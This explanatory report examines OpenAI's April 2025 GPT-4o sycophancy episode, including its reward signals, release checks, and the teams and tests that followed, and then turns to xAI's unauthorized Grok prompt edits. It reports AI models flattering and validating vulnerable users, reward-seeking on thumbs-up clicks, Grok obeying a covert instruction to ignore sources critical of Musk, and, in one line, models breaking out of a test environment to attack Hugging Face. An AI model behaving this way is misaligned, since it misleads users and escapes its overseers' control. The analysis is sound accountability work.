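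Separate tests can miss the problem. Suppose, with the same numbers, that engineers test the thumbs signal alone at a weight of 0.2. The frank answer wins by 0.70 to 0.58. Now suppose another change in the bundle has the same effect as moving 0.2 of the weight from the primary signal to thumbs. That change also passes when tested alone, but the two together bring the weight to 0.4, and the flattering answer wins.

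Real training uses far more prompts and answers than this example, so the shift would be less sudden. OpenAI has not published the actual weights, and it is unclear how much the other changes contributed. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The employees who spoke to the Times gave a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

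A signal like this may cause trouble even at a modest weight. Lambert argued that when reinforcement learning has several rewards, it exploits the simplest one. Sounding impressed by a portfolio is easier than judging it well. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, objected to the whole approach. He argued that training a model too hard on user metrics teaches it to manipulate users, whereas the cheating it may learn from too much training on mathematics problems is tolerable.

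### Whether the signal was new

OpenAI's longer account suggests that the thumbs signal was new. Willison was surprised that the company had apparently never used the clicks this way before, since it had been collecting them for years. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, also thought this was the first time, and considered it risky to reward a model for thumbs-up clicks at all.

The history seems to go back further. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report from December 2025, described an older method. ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side, millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on which answer they preferred. OpenAI called this LUPO internally, for "local user preference optimization". Low (2025) reposted the report as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

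According to people who worked on the model, versions trained heavily this way were hardly better at science or reasoning on internal tests. But when OpenAI put one anonymously on LM Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots, it did far better than expected. It also increased daily users, a change that one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. So engineers kept using such signals in later updates, even though some colleagues had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

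The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI was already training GPT-4o on side-by-side preferences and added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the April update. OpenAI's release notes support this reading. In August 2024, the company wrote that people "tend to prefer" an updated GPT-4o and that it was experimenting with methods based on user feedback. If the Journal's sources are right, the April update extended an approach that OpenAI had followed for a year and had already been warned about. OpenAI's post-mortem mentions neither the older method nor the warning.

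### Why the checks let the update through

OpenAI had a fairly long list of checks, and nearly all of them gave good results.

Offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and OpenAI used the scores to estimate how useful the model would be. The scores "generally looked good", including those from tests of behavior, but none of the tests in the release process specifically measured sycophancy.

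The safety evaluations could stop a launch, but they mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, such as someone who wants help with a crime. A sycophantic model harms well-meaning users who believe it. OpenAI also tested how its models answered questions about suicide and health, which is closer to this risk. But a model may respond properly to a direct question about suicide and still, over a long conversation, agree with a user's growing conviction that doctors are the enemy. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

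OpenAI probably did not red-team this update. It reserved red teaming for frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, and for products that introduced new kinds of risk. An update it considered subtle fit neither category. Its checks for severe dangers such as biological weapons also applied only to models that might be at the frontier, and they would not have measured flattery anyway.

The A/B test had a more basic weakness. It measured largely the same user reactions that OpenAI had trained the model to produce, so the model was almost certain to do well.

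OpenAI selected for pleasing answers both in training and in choosing among the finished models. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that engineers created many candidates for the April update, with slightly different training recipes, and narrowed them down to a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then compared those in the A/B test. Users preferred the answers of the winning version, which employees called HH, and came back to it more often from day to day.

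### What an average can hide

Even a better choice of metric would not have helped much if OpenAI looked only at averages. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 test users rate ChatGPT from 0 to 10, and the old version averages 7.0. With the new version, 9,990 of them are slightly happier and give it 7.3. The other ten come to serious harm and give it 1. The new average is:

(9,990 × 7.3 + 10 × 1) ÷ 10,000 = 7.29

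The new version appears to be a clear improvement. The ten might not even give it a low score, because someone may be delighted when a chatbot tells them they are a prophet. If those ten give it 10 instead, the average rises to 7.30. They may also stay for hours and return every day, which improves the return rate too.

One in a thousand of 500 million weekly users is 500,000 people. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* (2025) raised a similar objection to OpenAI's methods, that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and A/B tests go wrong when the best result for the typical user differs from the best result on average.

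The invented rate isn't far from a real one. After August 2025, OpenAI's safety systems team examined a sample of conversations and found that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people at the time, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT may not have caused these signs, and a newer model was the default by then. But at that rate, an A/B test with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, and a change from seven to ten would look like chance.

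To catch this kind of harm, a company has to look for it directly, for example by searching for conversations in which users seem to be losing touch with reality. In the spring of 2025, according to the Times, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for psychological distress.

### The tests that OpenAI could have used

Some of OpenAI's researchers were already studying how people become emotionally attached to chatbots. In the fall of 2024, they and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analyzed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. The study could not determine whether heavy use harms people or unhappy people use chatbots heavily. Still, it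 was a reason to doubt that frequent use means a chatbot is good for people.

OpenAI admitted that its research on emotional reliance and on mirroring, in which a model imitates the user's views or mood, had not become part of the release process. This looks like a failure of coordination, since one group was studying these problems while another prepared a release without a test for them.

Sycophancy was also already a known problem. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the discussion back to 2021, when the AI analyst Ajeya Cotra distinguished models that tell people what they want to hear from models that really help. In 2022, Anthropic developed an evaluation for sycophancy and found that reinforcement learning from human feedback did not remove it and might encourage it. Anthropic's test data was publicly available, so OpenAI could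 have run a basic test with little effort. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, also included the instruction "don't be sycophantic".

Several outsiders were astonished that OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy but no test for it. Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company "hadn't run the right tests", but also asked what such tests would have shown. That is a good question, because much of the early research measured whether a model changed its answer to match a user's politics or mistaken beliefs, and a model might do well on that and still praise every business plan a user shares.

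Testing for sycophancy does not eliminate it. In 2026, Anthropic reported sycophantic behavior in 38% of Claude's conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, in a passage that Willison quoted. But with a test, OpenAI would have had a number to weigh against the good A/B test results in April 2025. Without one, the only evidence against the update was the opinion of its expert testers.

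### The Model Behavior team's warning

OpenAI and its employees give somewhat different accounts of what the expert testers said about HH in their "vibe checks".

OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this testing. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of what it called "subjective flags". It released the update, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

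Employees told the Times about a more specific warning. The check was the job of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of that team said that HH had felt off to them because it was too eager to prolong the conversation and used over-the-top language to validate the user. Three employees said the team had created an internal Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

Both accounts could be literally true. A discussion on Slack may not count as "explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, and OpenAI acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Testers might also have complained about tone in their formal reports and used the word sycophancy only among themselves. But OpenAI's version suggests that its experts had a vague unease that nobody could interpret until later, while in the Times' version they had identified the fault,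 more or less by name.

The Times' account is probably closer to what happened inside the team, because it draws on several employees' descriptions and includes details too specific to have come from a vague feeling. However, most of the sources were anonymous, and the reporters did not publish any of the messages. It is still unknown how forcefully the team objected, whether it asked for a delay, and whether the people who made the decision ever read the channel.

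Model Behavior was also not an independent reviewer, because over the years it had helped to turn ChatGPT from what the Times called a "prudent robot" into a warm and empathetic friend. OpenAI described the people who did this testing as "experienced model designers". Designers know the product well enough to notice when its voice is wrong, as they did here, but they may be slower to ask whether a warm voice is a good idea.

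Joanne Jang, who led the team, answered questions on Reddit soon after the rollback and accepted some of the blame for how OpenAI had used feedback, writing, "We didn't bake in enough nuance." Jang also said some users had enjoyed the outgoing personality, especially for brainstorming. Their enjoyment helps to explain the good results in the A/B test, and why an objection based on taste might not have persuaded anyone.

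### Who made the decision

The Times came closer than OpenAI's post-mortem to naming the person who decided to launch HH. It reported that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update. Turley had joined OpenAI in 2022 after working at Dropbox and Instacart, and wanted to know how people used the product. In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Turley recalled that this was controversial among researchers, who asked why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

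Turley, the executive in charge of the update, was a product executive, and HH was the best candidate on a product metric, but this does not show that he alone approved the release. More than a year later, the public still does not know who made the decision. The Times did not identify the person, and neither has OpenAI. Georgetown Law's brief, by four former government technologists, lists who was "accountable for authorizing its release" among its open questions. The answer may eventually come from internal records, since eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports that state investigators have demanded documents about sycophancy and about how OpenAI keeps users engaged.

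Even without a name, it is possible to see how OpenAI had divided the responsibility:

| Group | Duty to check for flattery | Test for it | Power to stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Behavior | Yes, as part of ChatGPT's tone | No, only expert judgment | Apparently not |
| Safety staff | Not clearly | No | Yes, through other tests |
| Product leaders | Not clearly | No, their metrics rewarded it | Probably |

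No group had all three, so this was an ownership gap. The evidence for the gap is better than it is for Google, because OpenAI admitted the missing test and described its review of general model behavior as "less robust and formalized" than its review of recognized safety risks. It also wrote that it would start treating personality as a reason to block a launch, which implies that it had not done so before.

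According to the Times, managers also overruled a warning; OpenAI's account suggests they at least set aside a doubt. This explanation is compatible with the ownership gap. The people with the best view of the problem had no rule that would hold up the release, so they had to persuade someone, and they had only impressions to offer against charts. Lambert sympathized with the people who had to choose, since researchers learn to trust what they can measure and a new model nearly always has something odd about it. Mowshowitz was unsympathetic and argued that if the expert testers collectively find something wrong, the company should have to convince them before it can launch.

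The remedy depends on which account is correct. If the testers had only a vague feeling, a sycophancy test would probably have been enough, because it would have given them a measurement. If they had already identified the problem, a test might have strengthened their case, but giving them the power to delay a launch would matter more.

### Whether OpenAI wanted a flattering chatbot

Lambert attributed the failure to errors in training and evaluation. He wrote that a surprising number of respected people in AI believed a harsher explanation, that the update did what OpenAI wanted and the company regretted only the reaction. He disagreed, and said that leading people who train model behavior at several laboratories had told him that keeping users hooked was not remotely a concern.

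Those researchers may well have been sincere, but other people also influenced the model. The Journal's sources said that OpenAI tracked how much GPT-4o added to ChatGPT's daily users and celebrated the numbers at staff meetings. Eight state attorneys general took a harsher view in October 2026. Their lawsuits present the sycophancy of OpenAI's models as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users and increase engagement, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). No court has yet ruled on that claim.

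The public evidence indicates that OpenAI wanted people to use ChatGPT more often, measured whether they did, and chose HH partly for that reason. There is no good evidence that anyone wanted the model to flatter users. The company's own rules forbade flattery, and it withdrew HH within days. But selecting models by how often people return can produce flattery even if nobody intends it.

Haste is another possible cause. According to Georgetown Law's brief, OpenAI had reportedly cut the time and resources for safety testing that month, and it released GPT-4.1 on April 14 without a safety report. A rushed culture is therefore plausible, but it explains this failure less well, because more time for the same tests would have produced the same good scores.

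### The version that OpenAI restored

OpenAI said the model it brought back had "more balanced" behavior. The Times identified it as GG, the version released in late March, and reported that GG was sycophantic too. Altman had more or less conceded this during the uproar, when he wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions.

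*The User Is Always… a Genius!* names a different version, gpt-4o-2024-11-20, from November 2024. This is probably a mistake. OpenAI's release notes list updates to GPT-4o on January 29 and March 27, 2025, and the April 29 entry says the company reverted only "the most recent update", so the restored version should be the one from March. The November version may have looked like the latest official one because OpenAI had not yet given the March version a dated name for outside developers. OpenAI's posts do not name the restored version, so the identification rests on the Times and on this order of events.

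There were other signs of trouble before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded these to a few lieutenants and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the emails "got it on our radar" as a new kind of behavior.

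Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o confirmed to a man that he was Jesus Christ, and that when he pleaded for help on March 28, one day after GG's release, it replied in the role of God instead of directing him to a crisis line. This is weak evidence about GG in particular, because the allegation is unproven and the man's conversations may have started with an older version. But it is another reason to doubt that the problem began on April 24.

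This weakens OpenAI's technical explanation. If the thumbs signal first appeared in the April update, something earlier must have made the March version sycophantic. The obvious candidate is the older training on side-by-side preferences. The thumbs signal then strengthened the existing tendency until everyone could see it.

It also means that the rollback did more to end the embarrassment than the risk. GPT-4o remained the default until August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which flattered users less. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Not all of these cases involved GG, and OpenAI and some experts doubt how far a chatbot causes such crises. Still, GG had presumably passed the same checks a month before HH did. Slightly less absurd flattery can be harder to notice,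 and no public outcry followed GG's release.

### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI declared a "code orange" over sycophancy that spring and assigned more people to the problem. Its two posts contain a long list of promises, which mostly correspond to particular weaknesses:

| Weakness | Promised change |
|---|---|
| No release test for sycophancy | Add one, and test more of the behavior that the Model Spec describes |
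| Expert testers could not block a launch | Approve model behavior explicitly at each launch, and block a release over it even when A/B tests look good |
| A/B tests measured what people liked | Improve the tests, and give expert testing more weight when the two conflict |
| Training favored short-term feedback | Revise the training, and give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction |
| Few users tried the model before release | Add an optional "alpha" phase for volunteers |
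| Users knew little about updates | Announce even subtle ones and list their known limitations |
| One default personality for everyone | Offer a choice of personalities and more control over them |

The promise to block launches over behavior is the most important, because it addresses both the lack of authority and the lack of a test. OpenAI committed to act on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", so a future Model Behavior team's objection would count even without a perfect metric.

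But OpenAI did not specify who would approve a new model's behavior. If the head of ChatGPT does, the same person could hear from the expert testers and make the same decision again. Giving that authority to the Model Behavior team would give it a veto. A few months later, OpenAI moved the team to a different part of the company.

Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI also never promised to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. The plan to weight long-term satisfaction is an improvement, since users often tire of flattery, but it would not protect someone who comes to depend on flattery and stays satisfied with it for months. Sanmi Koyejo, a researcher at Stanford, told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. Revising the release process can stop a sycophantic model from reaching the public,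 but the next model will have the same tendency as long as its training rewards what users like.

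## How OpenAI reorganized responsibility for model behavior after April 2025

GPT-5, released on August 7, 2025, was the first large test of OpenAI's promises about model behavior. Until then, ChatGPT users still had GPT-4o. OpenAI had returned them to the March version and adjusted its system prompt, but the company later admitted that system prompt changes have "a more limited impact" than changes to post-training. The first training fix that OpenAI has described came with GPT-5.

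### A test for sycophancy

OpenAI published the first results of its promised sycophancy test with GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes the method. Staff used conversations that resembled real ChatGPT traffic and might provoke a bad response. Each model answered, and OpenAI scored how sycophantic the answers were. Lower scores are better:

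| Model | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, most recent version | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 |

The fast version, which replaced GPT-4o for most questions, scored about 64% lower than GPT-4o for sycophancy on fixed prompts. OpenAI also checked a random sample of real answers from early A/B tests and found that sycophancy was 69% less common in the new model's answers to free users and 75% less common in those to paying users. These fairly similar results suggest that the fixed prompts were a reasonable imitation of real use.

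The card doesn't explain how the grading worked or give the original rate of sycophancy. A 69% reduction would bring the rate down to 3.1% if 10% of GPT-4o's answers to free users were sycophantic, or to 0.31% if 1% were. The card also gives no score for HH, the version OpenAI withdrew in April, so it doesn't show whether the new test would have caught that failure.

OpenAI also used its sycophancy scores as a reward signal in training. The example of the painter who asked about a portfolio shows why this can work. With a weight of 0.4 on thumbs-up clicks, the frank answer scored 0.60 and the flattering one 0.66, so training favored flattery. Suppose a grader rates sycophancy at 0.1 for the frank answer and 0.8 for the flattering one, and OpenAI subtracts a tenth of that rating from each total. Even this small penalty would make the frank answer win, by 0.59 to 0.58.

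But suppose the model finds a third answer that pleases the painter just as much but flatters more subtly, so the grader rates its sycophancy at only 0.2. It scores 0.66 − 0.02 = 0.64 and beats both other answers. A penalty removes the flattery that the grader can detect and may leave the rest. If OpenAI graded the final test the same way as the training, the test would miss subtle flattery too, much as the A/B test missed the problem in April. The new arrangement is still a big improvement, since at least one signal now penalizes flattery directly.

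Sycophancy scores are harder to find for later models. OpenAI's safety reports for GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026), an update to GPT-5.6 (August) and GPT-6 Astra (September) contain no sycophancy score in their sections on safety and health. OpenAI may still run the test privately, and a company can reasonably stop publishing a result that no longer changes much, as OpenAI has done with other tests on which its models score almost perfectly. But a promise to test for sycophancy is less useful to outsiders if they cannot see whether a new model does worse than the last one.

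### Tests of long conversations

The newer reports focus on users in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's default model, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts. The company reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the behavior it wanted. It also created test sets for mental health and unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT.

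OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) explains that by May 2026 the company was testing models with simulated users. The simulated user holds a long conversation with the model and adapts to its replies, and OpenAI measures the share of the model's messages that comply with company policies. These tests address the weakness in long conversations that OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for the August update, gives these scores:

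| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.4% | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, original version | 99.6% | 96.5% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 98.1% | 98.8% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 99.1% | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 98.1% | 96.1% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 97.7% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

OpenAI designed the conversations to be difficult, so failures are far more common in them than in ordinary use. The tests also don't cover all of sycophancy, since a model could tell the painter that a weak portfolio was brilliant and still pass all three.

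### Whether a bad score stops a launch

The GPT-5 card discusses sycophancy, invented facts and deception in the same chapter as hateful content and help with crime, which is some evidence that OpenAI changed its safety review so that bad behavior could block a release. However, the card gives no sycophancy score at which OpenAI would stop a launch.

The August 2026 update is a better test of the promise, because one of the scores got worse. GPT-5.6 Sol broke OpenAI's policies in 9.9% of its messages in the self-harm conversations, compared with 3.3% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI acknowledged that the decline was statistically significant but released the model anyway, saying that "online experimentation" had shown no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It said it would keep monitoring after launch and investigate why the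 two kinds of test gave different results.

This decision may have been right. Sol still did better in the self-harm conversations than the model people had been using in May, and evidence from real users is usually more representative than evidence from simulated ones. The online experiment was also better than the A/B test of April 2025, because OpenAI checked for bad answers as well as user satisfaction.

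But conversations about self-harm are a small fraction of all conversations, so a limited experiment may contain too few of them to reveal a change. OpenAI's May 2025 promise also covered proxy measurements, which include scores from simulated conversations. In August 2026 the proxy score got worse while the online results looked good, and OpenAI followed the online results. The promise didn't require it to stop for every bad score, but it was about this kind of conflict, and OpenAI has not explained how large a decline would have made it stop.

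OpenAI does have firm rules for models that might break into computers. In 2026, some of its models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI then introduced "blocking" alignment evaluations, which Astra had to go through before most employees could use it as a coding agent. OpenAI also paused internal work that did not meet its new safeguards. It has described nothing as strict for a model that flatters people, although it reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

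### Alpha testing and release notes

OpenAI was more cautious in what it promised about alpha testing. It planned to let volunteers try models before release only "in some cases", which makes the promise almost impossible to break. In the later safety reports, the evidence from real users comes from A/B tests and online experiments, in which people don't choose to take part and may not know they have a new model. Volunteers would be less representative, but they could describe what feels wrong, which usage statistics don't show.

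The evidence that OpenAI kept its promises is clearest for its promise to announce even subtle updates. Soon after the rollback, OpenAI opened a public page of safety scores that it planned to update between major launches, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. By late 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed separate reports for individual updates, including one to GPT-6 Luna on October 29. OpenAI also corrects these reports. In September 2026, it revised Astra's health scores because it had set up the test incorrectly.

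That is far more information than users received in April 2025, but it is mostly about safety. Users won't learn much from self-harm scores about whether the next ChatGPT update will be more flattering.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

GPT-5 flattered people less, but many users disliked it and found it cold, and some mourned GPT-4o as a lost friend. OpenAI had intended to retire GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but after the backlash it let paying users choose the old model again. About a week after the launch, it also made GPT-5 warmer and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. This was a good use of the new test, which let OpenAI check whether making the model friendlier had also made it more flattering.

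GPT-4o remained available until February 13, 2026, more than nine months after the rollback. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that it was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company withdrew it. There is a reasonable argument for the delay, since most people who chose GPT-4o were presumably adults who liked its company, and removing it suddenly could have distressed them. But the users most attached to it were probably also the ones most at risk from it.

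Because of this long overlap, the reported harm is better evidence of how long OpenAI left a known problem in place than of whether GPT-5 fixed it. Silberling described GPT-4o as the center of several lawsuits over self-harm and delusions. The New York Times' count of nearly 50 mental health crises dates from November 2025, when GPT-5 had been the default for only about three months. In a wrongful-death suit over an American teenager, OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*.

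OpenAI's managers were worried about competitors. In October 2025, according to the Times, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" because the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A memo linked to the announcement set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The company had used the same label that spring for the opposite problem, sycophancy.

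In December, Altman followed with a "code red" memo. The Wall Street Journal reported that he called for improving ChatGPT through better use of "user signals", which include one-click feedback. This feedback is less dangerous than it was in April because there is now a sycophancy penalty. There was no request for flattery in either memo, but the executive who had overseen the HH update announced a new target for daily use only half a year after it.

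### Where the Model Behavior team went

OpenAI merged Model Behavior, the team of roughly 14 researchers that had noticed something wrong with HH, into a larger group called Post-Training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, announced the change in a staff memo that TechCrunch reported in September 2025. He wanted the team's work to be closer to the development of the core models. Joanne Jang, the team's founder, left it to start a new group that designs ways for people to work with AI.

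The merger makes some sense for sycophancy. The fault in HH came from its reward signals, and by the time Model Behavior tried the finished model, the only choices left were to release it or hold it back. A researcher inside Post-Training can object to a reward signal months earlier, when it is easier to change. But the team now answers to the manager responsible for finishing the model. If it dislikes the result, it has to criticize its own group's work, possibly just before a deadline. OpenAI has not said whether the merged team can delay a launch, a power Model Behavior lacked in April.

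Teams outside Post-Training are also responsible for model behavior. According to the job advertisements described earlier, one personality team is in Post-Training and another is in a group that works on agents. Another group, led by Andrea Vallone, worked on model policy, including how ChatGPT should respond to people who show signs of distress or emotional dependence. Vallone left at the end of 2025.

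Several teams can successfully share responsibility for model behavior, since a coding agent and a chatbot for lonely people need to behave differently. The risk is that each team checks only the personality it built, and no team checks the model as a whole.

### Safety teams join research

In July 2026, OpenAI also reorganized its safety staff. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and his teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese.

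Chen said it was "important that our safety work is integrated with frontier-model development". He wanted safety staff to be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less independence, and less power to delay or block a product, than one that reports separately. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* includes both arguments but doesn't name the critics.

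Chen's argument fits the April 2025 failure better than the critics' does. As far as outsiders know, no safety team objected to HH, so a more independent one would probably have let it through too. Safety staff who had helped choose the reward signals might have noticed the danger. The critics' argument is more relevant now that OpenAI has tests. When a test shows a decline, as one did for self-harm with the August 2026 release, somebody has to argue for waiting. That release came less than a month after the merger, and OpenAI has not said whether any safety staff argued for a delay.

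Chen gave a second reason in a staff memo obtained by Wired. OpenAI was "training models at a much faster cadence", and the time between releases had shortened greatly. Integration may be the only practical way for safety staff to keep up. But faster releases also make it harder to keep a promise OpenAI made in May 2025 to give more weight to experts who spend a long time talking to each model. A tester may need days to notice that a model is slightly sycophantic, while an automated test can run overnight.

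OpenAI has also lost many of the people who knew how the earlier system worked. Joshua Achiam, formerly head of mission alignment, resigned four days before the news about Heidecke, according to Gizmodo. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports the departures of Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who stayed less than a year. These departures don't show that anyone was overruled, but they make it harder to keep a promise to trust the judgment of experienced staff.

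In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes such as biological or computer attacks. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson told The Next Web that the leaders for each type of risk all reported to Jain, "our head of safety" (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The two accounts may differ mainly over what counts as disbanding, since no one disputes that senior staff now handle the risks by subject. The team was never responsible for checking ChatGPT's tone, so the dispute does little to clarify who checks for sycophancy.

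### Who can stop a release over behavior today

The changes since April 2025 affect the three parts of ownership differently:

| | April 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to check for flattery | Model Behavior, as part of ChatGPT's tone | Post-Training's personality staff, probably shared with safety teams |
| Test | None for sycophancy | One for sycophancy since GPT-5, though results are not always public, plus tests for emotional reliance and mental health |
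| Authority to stop a release | Apparently nobody on behavior grounds alone | Promised, but OpenAI has not named who holds it |

OpenAI supplied the test, the easiest part, within about three months. It is still unclear who has the authority to prevent a launch. Glaese is the most obvious person to raise an objection, because the safety teams report to her and her title covers both research and safety. Chen, as chief research officer, seems to be the lowest-ranking executive over both the safety teams and the people who train ChatGPT's personality. But Chen promised safety staff a role in "shaping" launch decisions, which is less than the power to prevent a launch. Turley's product organization may still make the final decision on what goes into ChatGPT, as it may have in April 2025.

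OpenAI can hold a model back. In August 2026, it slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached the company's "critical" threshold. The Next Web noted that OpenAI did not say who made that decision either. The decision also depended on a written threshold for a catastrophic danger, and OpenAI has published no such threshold for sycophancy.

The one body outside management with formal power over releases is the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit foundation that oversees OpenAI. It can delay a release until the company deals with its concerns. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that these concerns include the effect of chatbots on people's mental health, so the committee could probably stop a dangerously sycophantic model. Kolter would not say whether it had ever stopped any model. A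 small committee is unlikely to examine the tone of every ChatGPT update, so it would have to hear about a problem from the staff who found it.

The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) doubts that the foundation supervises the company as closely as the restructuring agreements of October 2025 intended, and suspects that the foundation lacks the necessary staff and access. The group is critical of OpenAI and concedes that much of the relevant information is not public. But its concern is plausible, because a warning like the one about HH would probably reach the foundation only if a manager passed it on.

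## Grok's unauthorized prompt changes, February and May 2025

The faults in Gemini and GPT-4o got past pre-release checks. Grok failed twice in the first half of 2025, when it was already in use. Each time, someone at Elon Musk's company xAI edited the system prompt, and Grok's answers changed immediately. xAI said nobody had approved either edit.

Grok has its own website and also replies publicly on X when a user tags it in a post. By spring 2025, people on X were regularly asking it to settle their arguments.

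### February: an instruction to ignore sources

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and Musk promoted it as "maximally truth-seeking". Within days it was embarrassing him. It named Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation on X, and users posted screenshots in which it said that he and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), xAI dealt with the death penalty answers by adding a line to the system prompt until it could find the cause.

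On February 23, X user Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of another line in Grok's instructions: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." eWeek reported that a user had found it by asking Grok to print the instructions it followed when asked who spread the most disinformation on X.

The line was in the part of the prompt that deals with search results, which made its effect hard to see. If a search returned ten articles and four accused Musk of spreading misinformation, Grok would write its answer from the other six. The answer would still cite sources, so a reader would have no reason to think any were missing.

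Igor Babuschkin, the xAI co-founder who led its engineering, confirmed that the line was real. He blamed an employee who had edited the prompt without checking with anyone because they thought it "would help" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said that xAI had reverted the line as soon as users pointed it out, and that Musk "was not involved at any point".

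Babuschkin also said the system was "working as it should", because xAI let users see its prompts. Users caught the line only after it had gone live, and no one at xAI seems to have caught it before then. The prompt also told Grok not to display its instructions. Babuschkin said xAI did this to stop Grok from reciting them in ordinary answers. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Grok Grok* that xAI could have told Grok to reveal them only when asked.

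It is unclear whether xAI required anyone to review such an edit. Babuschkin wrote that he wished the employee "would have talked to me or asked for confirmation", which makes asking sound optional. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, replied, "People can make changes to Grok's system prompt without review?" The exchange appears in VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*. But The Decoder reported that a review before a larger update had failed to catch the change. xAI needed a more careful reviewer if that report is right, or a rule requiring review if it had none.

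### May: South Africa in unrelated replies

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, the claim that white farmers there are victims of a racially motivated campaign of killing. Journalists, courts and human rights groups have widely disputed this claim.

When a baseball podcast asked Grok about the shortstop Gunnar Henderson's statistics, Grok answered and then began a monologue about attacks on white farmers, as 404 Media reported in *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Other users got similar replies when they asked about a picture of a dog and HBO's name changes. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that when some users told Grok it was off topic, it apologized and then wrote more about South Africa.

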